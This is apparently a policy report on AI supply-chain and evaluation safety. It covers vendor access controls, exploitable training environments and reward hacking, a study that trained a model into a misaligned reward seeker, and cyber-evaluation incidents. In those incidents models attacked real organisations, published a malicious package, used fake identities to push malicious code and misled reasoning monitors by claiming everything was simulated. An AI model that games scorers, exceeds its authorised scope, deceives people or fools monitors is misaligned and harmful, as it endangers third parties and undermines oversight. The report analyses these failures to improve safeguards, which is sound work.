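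Each worker needs a separate login. If several contractors share an account, as in Bloomberg's story, the lab can't tell which of them used the model, and it can't remove one without locking out the rest. IANS recommends short-lived credentials and strict separation of vendors' systems, and it warns companies not to treat a "preview" model as less critical than a finished one. The lab should also limit each key to a list of permitted models. Mythos Preview became available through a route that was already open, so a lab should block existing keys from each new model until someone grants them access.

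Logging has to keep working when blocking is off, since that is when the lab most needs a record. The two should have separate switches. Turning either off should require a second person's approval, and it should turn back on automatically after a set time. A useful log records the worker, the model, the assignment and the full conversation. The lab should keep the log where the vendor can't alter it, watch for unusual use, such as biology questions from someone hired to judge poetry, and treat a sudden absence of flags as a fault. The lab should also tell workers that it records their conversations, because that is fair to them and discourages misuse.

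Vendors also have to remove people's access promptly when they leave. Freelancers often stop working on a project without resigning, so nobody files the form that would close their account. Access should end automatically when an assignment ends or after a week or two without work, and on the same day if the vendor dismisses someone. The lab can test this every month by asking each vendor for the names of people who have left and checking whether any of their logins still work.

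## 2025 to 2026: suppliers of training environments

Contractors need access to a model to misuse it, but makers of training environments can do harm without any, through the scorers they write.

### What labs buy

An environment gives the model a workspace and tools. Each task in it adds an instruction and an automatic scorer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, the task is to build a table of revenue by region, and the scorer compares the result with a reference answer. An environment like this may hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

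Demand for training environments grew after OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. Labs then wanted tasks from ordinary office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* reported in September 2025 that the labelling firms Mercor and Surge were investing more in environments as the industry moved from fixed data sets to interactive simulations. Turing, which began by matching companies with programmers, has also moved into environments, according to Contrary Research. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* describes Mercor's 2026 purchase of Deeptune, a specialist in environments.

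Estimates of the market's size differ widely. Anthropic's leaders had only discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was the largest buyer but was spending tens of millions of dollars a year.

Epoch AI gathered prices from 18 people in the industry in early 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five, so labs have a strong reason to buy tasks that their competitors can also buy. A defect in one of those tasks can affect several labs' models.

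Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and said quality was hard to maintain while producing more tasks. One researcher complained that many suppliers used AI to produce buggy copies of websites that were useless for training. Another worried that the contractors hired to write tasks were using chatbots to write them.

### A test that accepts the wrong answer

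Suppose a program counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. A model is asked to fix it, and the scorer checks only that the program reports 29 days between February 1 and March 1, 2024. The model can pass by making the program account for leap years. It can also pass by adding a line that changes any answer of 28 to 29, but the program then gets every four-week interval wrong.

The training software compares each attempt's score with the average. If 30% of attempts pass, a passing attempt scores 0.7 above average and a failing one 0.3 below. The software cannot distinguish an honest pass from one obtained by cheating, so in the simplest case it multiplies the chances of both by the same factor until no attempt fails.

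| What the model does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Handles leap years properly | 10% | 33% |
| Changes 28 to 29 | 20% | 67% |
| Fails the test | 70% | 0% |

The score has risen from 30% to 100%, but the share of correct programs has risen only from 10% to 33%. The model has mostly learned to satisfy the test, a habit it can carry over to tasks that don't involve dates. In experiments with a small neural network, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found a worse outcome, in which correct answers eventually became rarer while the score kept rising. Only a separate audit could catch this decline.

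Tests for real tasks can also accept wrong fixes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked AI models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs. One wrong fix set the required values only for the file names that appeared in the test.

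Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts from a public data set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged most of these differences harmless but counted 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. No person checked those judgements. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a login service, so a model was rewarded for writing unsafe code.

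### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Researchers have known for a decade that reinforcement learning can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program that learned to collect rewards at the expense of every other measure of success. Such programs only played games, so their failures did no damage outside them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that learning to cheat in training could change a language model's behaviour more broadly. They gave a model information about reward hacking and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage the research project's code. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during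 training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated but no longer became broadly misaligned, perhaps because it had not learned to see itself as breaking rules.

### The April 2026 freeze

Anthropic had already been checking its environments for cheating. In February 2026, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits and changed the environments.

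According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, the company checked for loopholes before training and monitored the model's attempts during it. The check before training found many faults, but Anthropic had not measured how many it missed. In a test, a main part of the monitoring software reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheats. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that would earn points, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI scorer accepted it.

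In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, another fault let the code that assigned rewards read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

Anthropic says that by spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People had to judge every environment that the automated system flagged, and faults were coming in faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the software that ran them. It also wrote a common specification for rewards and environments, asked the staff responsible for each environment to test it, and rebuilt its review process.

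During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Their defects included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as loopholes, so the share that rewarded cheating was probably smaller. The flagged environments' share of training time may also have been different. Some defects escaped detection, so the true share of faulty environments may have been higher.

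Human reviewers then dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This is an easy mistake to make when many warnings are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are defective, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 90 sound ones, so half of its warnings are false. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct warnings, 18 defective environments stay in use, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed. At the end of August, Anthropic was tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

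In its September assessment of its models' unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic described computer-use tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts, and justified this by reasoning that the website was only a simulation. This behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so the environments did not clearly reinforce it.

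### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

Anthropic trained a model on faulty environments to find out what its checks might be preventing. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Claude Opus a large amount of reinforcement learning on 80 real production environments. Models had cheated in some of these during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

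The researchers then put the model through simulations based on that summer's security incidents. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In other tests it tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons because a scorer seemed likely to reward it, and tried to evade safety monitoring. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system even after describing it as real.

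Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in these simulations. Anthropic also tested eight of its production models on a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of them attacked, while the model trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the difference reflects willingness rather than skill.

This is strong evidence that a lot of cheating in training can make a model dangerous, but it does not show how much cheating that takes. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic had flagged just over a tenth of its normal mix. A small share of bad tasks might not make a model dangerous, or a few especially bad ones might cause most of the harm.

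The trained model had more reinforcement learning than the starting model as well as more opportunities to cheat, so the extra training itself might explain its worse results. Training a second copy of the starting model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects. The production models also had large amounts of reinforcement learning but did well, which suggests that extra training alone was not the cause.

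Everything happened in simulation, with another AI model supplying the simulated systems' responses. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and it behaved well when there was no clear scorer to please. A lab could therefore run its usual behaviour tests on such a model and see little wrong, so it can't rely on tests of the finished model to judge whether its suppliers' environments were sound.

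Other researchers have found milder effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained on exploitable environments learned to seek apparent success, but did so only on tasks similar to those in training. A comment on that post quotes OpenAI as finding no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 research on one of its own models. However, that model very rarely cheated successfully during training, so the result is weak evidence of what frequent cheating would do. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found that learned exploits transferred to other tasks in limited ways. Other models could also pick up the exploits by training on the first model's answers, sometimes with no loss in standard test scores.

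None of this shows that a supplier caused a known incident. Anthropic has not disclosed how many of the flagged environments, or of the 80 in the experiment, came from vendors. It wrote that "we were producing" environments too quickly, which suggests that many were its own. It appears to buy some, since Dataconomy reports that the start-up Mechanize was working with Anthropic. Anthropic also could not identify a single root cause for its models' behaviour in the incidents it studied.

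The most direct accusation against suppliers comes from *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), which says that data vendors sell unreliable environments to Chinese labs and that the labs assign too few people to check them. It also says that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through the code's change history. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking partners and donations for an auditing service, and they offer no measurements of what vendors sold.

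### What suppliers must do

A supplier needs to show that every task can be solved honestly. It can run a reference solution through the scorer, or have someone complete the task without seeing that solution. Labs also use a filter that takes less work. People told Epoch AI that they wanted a model to pass a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly to rule out impossible tasks. This filter removes impossible tasks that have no loophole, but it keeps the ones a model can pass by cheating unless someone reads the successful attempts. It also discards some good tasks, because a model that can honestly solve a task 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time.

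Some training tasks should be impossible, as long as the scorer rewards the right response. Anthropic builds tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Suppliers should label such tasks so that nobody later mistakes them for broken ones and changes them to reward success.

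The scorer needs as much testing as the task. It should accept several different correct solutions and reject wrong ones, including those written by a capable model that has been told to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that such an attack found exploits in 22% of 1,860 public tasks. Closing one loophole often left others open, so a supplier should repeat the attack after each repair.

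Repairs can also break a task. When Rajan had an AI model write new tests to close loopholes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the official fix. An AI judge rated seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Suppliers should run each new test on both a correct solution and the cheat it is meant to stop, rather than rely on another model's assessment that the test works.

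Careful checking of training tasks is affordable. Rajan reports that the maintainers of one coding benchmark reviewed 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' time and repaired or retired 480 of them. That is about 33 minutes a task, or $55 at $100 an hour. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing to train on a single task, so even a check costing several times $55 would be a small part of the total.

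Suppliers also have to disclose defects, including ones they discover after the sale. If a supplier has sold the same task to several labs, it should warn all of them when one finds a loophole. Contracts need to allow this, because labs like to keep their training priorities secret. In return, a lab that catches its model cheating should send the supplier enough detail to fix the task, since suppliers often don't know how customers use their environments and may never see a model's attempts.

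A certificate should apply to one exact version of an environment. After the freeze, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. Bought environments need the same rule for any change to the task, the scorer or the underlying software. They also need retesting when the lab starts to train a more capable model. Sonnet 5.5 cheated successfully on more than twice as many of Rajan's tasks as Sonnet 4 had, although nobody had changed the tests.

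## April to August 2026: evaluation contractors and containment

Test environments can be faulty too, and a fault in a hacking test can let a model attack real companies. In 2026 this happened in environments built by Irregular, a private evaluator, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed. One of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, targeted real people in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where staff had opened the connection on purpose.

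### Why containment rests on the environment

All of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions usually don't specify a method, because the testers want to know which methods the model can come up with.

Evaluators run these exercises with the safeguard classifiers off so that they can see what the model is able to do. In the Irregular tests, the usual misuse monitoring was also off. The models kept their safety training, so they could still refuse or stop, but a lab tests a new model partly because it does not yet know how the model will behave.

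That leaves the environment to contain the model. Anthropic admitted on August 31 that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It explained that hacking tests need more than one layer because they favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and because labs run them many thousands of times. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will.

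Anthropic later checked its three main incidents against the kind of safeguards the tests lacked. It found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three. A tester could keep some of that protection without distorting the score by blocking only actions aimed outside the practice network.

### What happened in Irregular's environments

Anthropic began looking for escapes on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six runs, the earliest in April, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three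 organisations.

Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, and evidently neither company checked that the two matched.

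The July count was too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

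| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | What the model did once its target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked one company, took login details and user data, and deleted records | Recognised in every run that the company was real, and continued |
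| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided again that it was a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. In two of the four runs, the model inferred that the real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reported in its July post that the model had accessed several hundred rows of the company's live data, and the September assessment added that it had deleted records.

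Mythos 5 nearly stopped early in its run, when it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. If so, luck helped limit the damage, because an ordinary developer could have installed the package in that hour.

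In July, Anthropic saw a hopeful pattern because only the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped. It warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. Its later work further weakened the evidence for this pattern, because the internal model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from points in its transcript. The model's decision to stop may therefore have been luck.

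Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on July 29, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had also been told they had no internet access. One of them broke into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a target with the same name as a real website, so their models may have attacked the same site, but neither company has named the site involved.

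Meta confirmed its own incident in the first week of August. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" for the incidents at all three companies. The firm said there were "no current open issues" but declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, so all that is known is that at least three labs were affected.

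No victim is known to have raised the alarm. Anthropic had reached two of its three affected organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents also show concentration risk, because one evaluator's mistake let out models from three competing labs. Sharing an evaluator had one advantage, since Anthropic's warning probably helped Irregular find OpenAI's incident within two days.

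### How many transcripts someone would have had to read

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. It has not published the size of the sample. Suppose a reviewer reads a randomly chosen share f of all transcripts and recognises every bad run. The chance of finding at least one of the six is:

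1 − (1 − f)^6

For a 1% sample, that is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. Finding one bad run would be enough, because it would prompt a search of all the rest. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer recognises only half of the bad runs they read.

| Share read | Transcripts, out of 141,006 | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
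| 5% | 7,050 | 26% | 14% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
| 25% | 35,252 | 82% | 55% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% | 74% |

People could not read this many transcripts. At an hour per transcript, one person would need more than 17 years of full-time work to read a 25% sample, and Mythos 5's transcript alone contains 1,881 actions. An AI reviewer is fast enough but may fail to recognise an incident in what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

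Even reading all 141,006 transcripts would not have found the January incident, because it was in the set that the July search missed. Sampling also happens too late to protect the victim.

Checking the network would have taken much less work. If an environment is meant to be sealed, a single successful connection to the outside proves there is a fault, so nobody has to judge what the model was thinking. A tester could have tried to open an ordinary website from inside the environment before the first run. Repeating this test automatically before each later run would also catch any connection opened by accident since the first test.

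### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI started its test on July 25 to compare a new practice network with an existing one. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, which was normal in its hacking tests at the time. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs by seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

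| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to have fixed it and tried again. It stopped only when it used up the run's text allowance.

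The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that an alert person rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

If the two models were equally likely to overstep and every run were independent, Mythos 5 would overstep this much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run that went wrong reused an access token that another lab's model had left in public. Internet access had therefore also connected agents that were supposed to work separately.

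AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of July 28, the fourth day, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged the unusual route. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, its traffic might have looked like the downloads that AISI allowed.

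AISI named several causes:

- The model pursued a difficult goal persistently and tried routes that its testers had not intended. Nobody had told it to deceive people.
- Some prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible within the rules.
- AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
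- The prompt did not tell the models how they could use the internet, or to avoid deceiving people.

The faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour, because models also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the machines did not protect people the agents could reach over the internet.

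| | Irregular's environments | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the models knew about it | The prompt told them they had none | They had it, with no rules for its use |
| First noticed by | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security team |
| Longest known delay | About seven months (January to August) | Three days |
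| Known result | Real systems entered at several organisations | No successful attack on a real target |

AISI then looked for earlier cases. In August, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts so far. AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

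### The dispute over cause

Irregular presents its incidents as a configuration error. Its spokesperson stressed to Martin that the incidents involved no sandbox escape and no "sophisticated cyber action". The Next Web similarly wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

This is correct but incomplete. The models used access that was already open, and their methods were mostly basic. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

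But an open connection does not explain why only some models misused it. All 122 of AISI's runs had open internet access, and in 112 of them the models did nothing that AISI counted as unsanctioned. The methods in Mythos 5's attack were unsophisticated, but the model took more than a thousand actions trying to get its package published, and even tried to obtain money for a phone number it needed to open an account.

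The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, blames the rules instead. He points out that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published its exact prompt, and he concludes from it that the models found loopholes and broke no rules. That fits what they did online, since the prompt did not say how they could use the internet, but not everything they did inside the test. The faulty prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of the 10 runs with that error.

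Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents twice. On July 30, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. On August 31, it added two alignment failures to its explanation: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements.

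Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to this change. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so only three times, or about 1% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the fresh copies saw each output without the rest of the run, in which the prompt had said there was no internet access. A person given the same false information would also have been slower to recognise that the systems were real.

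A second experiment avoids that problem. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and varied the evidence it saw. With more signs of a real internet, the share of attempts in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the attack had depended on an honest belief that nothing was real, more doubt should have led to fewer attacks.

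When a message stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model stopped in 90% of attempts when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

These results cast some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet, because a rule whose effect halves in three turns offers little protection in a run of 1,881 actions. A rule given at the start might work better than one given to a model already committed to an attack, but the experiment did not test this.

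AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results, so a lab cannot solve it by avoiding one model.

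Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that can convince itself of this in a test could also do so outside one. But in most tests the belief is true. A model that attacks people it has correctly identified as simulated has harmed nobody, and it may or may not attack real people.

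The same difficulty affects the evidence that newer models are safer. In Anthropic's recreation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI also found a marked improvement in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better training may be the reason, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Comparing the same models on tasks they believe are real would help settle this, but nobody can do that for hacking without risking another incident.

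Critics have also argued that Anthropic's own monitoring should have caught the runs, and Anthropic has largely conceded this. It wrote in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and in August that its security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all".

The timing supports the critics. Each of Anthropic's seven bad runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action, had formed its plan by the 70th and published the package only around the 1,400th. Anyone watching the network would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, though it built them after July, with these cases in mind. Reviewing more runs afterwards would have been a weaker remedy, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors designed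 for that.

The configuration error was therefore the most important failure for containment, since closing the connection would have prevented the harm whichever model was running. Misalignment determined what the models did with the open connection. Both AISI and Anthropic now accept that the two failures combined. In its October account, AISI (2026) adds that an environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An evaluator cannot excuse a faulty sandbox by blaming the model, because the purpose of the test is often to find out how the model behaves.

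### METR's reviews

Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four Irregular incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR had not published its findings by early December. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its own incident.

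METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders. In the same update, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a large amount of credit. The key gave access only to public models.

Two METR reports on Anthropic have appeared since the incidents, but neither investigates what happened in them. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do their October review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they did not have the access those arrangements offer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and METR had much greater access for it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could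 help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether those conclusions depended on the removed evidence.

An incident review should contain fewer commercial secrets, but Anthropic would have good reasons to withhold the victims' names and attack details. METR could omit both and still answer the main open questions: who was supposed to check the connection, what the contract with Irregular required, and whether anyone saw a warning before July.

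## August to December 2026: new duties for vendors, auditors and labs

On August 31, 2026, before anyone had finished investigating the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices. It resumed outside hacking tests on those terms. Over the next three months, the White House and members of Congress asked who should make sure that such tests are safe. Most of the resulting duties fall on labs and apply to vendors only through their contracts with labs.

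### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

Anthropic wants every hacking test to run, by default, in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the API of the model under test, which addresses the open connection in Irregular's environments. The tester must also keep the API keys outside the sandbox, so that a model that takes it over can't use them elsewhere. A test like AISI's, which gave models internet access on purpose, would now need an exception. Anthropic and the tester would first have to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that exceeded its limits.

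A model could still escape through the connection to the API. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through the one outside connection their test allowed, so testers should examine the software that relays requests to the API as carefully as the sandbox.

Testers must verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation, which would probably have exposed the mistake at Irregular. They should also study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tell the model to try to escape. People supervise this trial closely, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. The trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It is meant to find unknown flaws like those OpenAI's models exploited in July.

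If a model fails to escape in n independent attempts, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the model might still escape in 1% of runs. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length, since some evaluations consist of thousands of runs.

Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable. Models tend to look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible, as they did in OpenAI's and AISI's tests. A person or a script can usually show that a task is solvable by completing it, but this is harder for the most realistic tests. AISI built Zero Energy without planting a way in, so nobody could be sure it was solvable until a model broke in. Such tests are one of the best measures of the strongest models, so the rule should still allow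 them if the model has an honest way to finish, such as reporting that it found no route.

Every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, with the limits phrased as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, but the description would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation. Stating the scope also addresses the gap in AISI's incident, in which the prompt gave no rules for using the internet. The practices do not include repeating the limits during a long run, even though reminders quickly lost their effect on Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiments.

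Finally, testers should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes beyond its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. This addresses the delays in noticing the incidents at Irregular and AISI. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules. Fixed rules for network traffic are safer for containment, because Mythos 5's reasoning had misled monitors that read it.

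### Who checks, and what the practices leave out

Anthropic's announcement does not specify an inspector or a penalty. Testers verify their own environments, and Anthropic's main sanction is to withhold its models. With little extra work, Anthropic could check more by requiring each tester to send an automatic record before every batch of runs, showing that an attempt to open an outside website had failed.

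The practices apply in full only to hacking tests in which a partner uses its own sandbox, agents or test software. Anthropic is writing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without hacking safeguards. The published list does not specify how soon testers must tell the lab about an incident, how long they must keep their logs, or what they must require of their own suppliers.

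On August 4, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies riskier tests, assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for passwords, monitoring and stopping a run. The review was also to cover how testers notify the company. AISI had stopped its test on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it until August 3.

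OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other labs to agree on shared practices, and it announced that Irregular was writing a white paper on containment. The paper could help other testers avoid Irregular's mistake, but no one would be required to follow it. Its value would also depend on whether anyone outside Irregular has confirmed that the firm follows its own advice.

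Neither lab's announcement sets rules for labelling vendors, even though the gap in biological safeguards on those vendors' platforms lasted longer than any known testing incident and gave far more people access to a less protected model.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.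 When they release a model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

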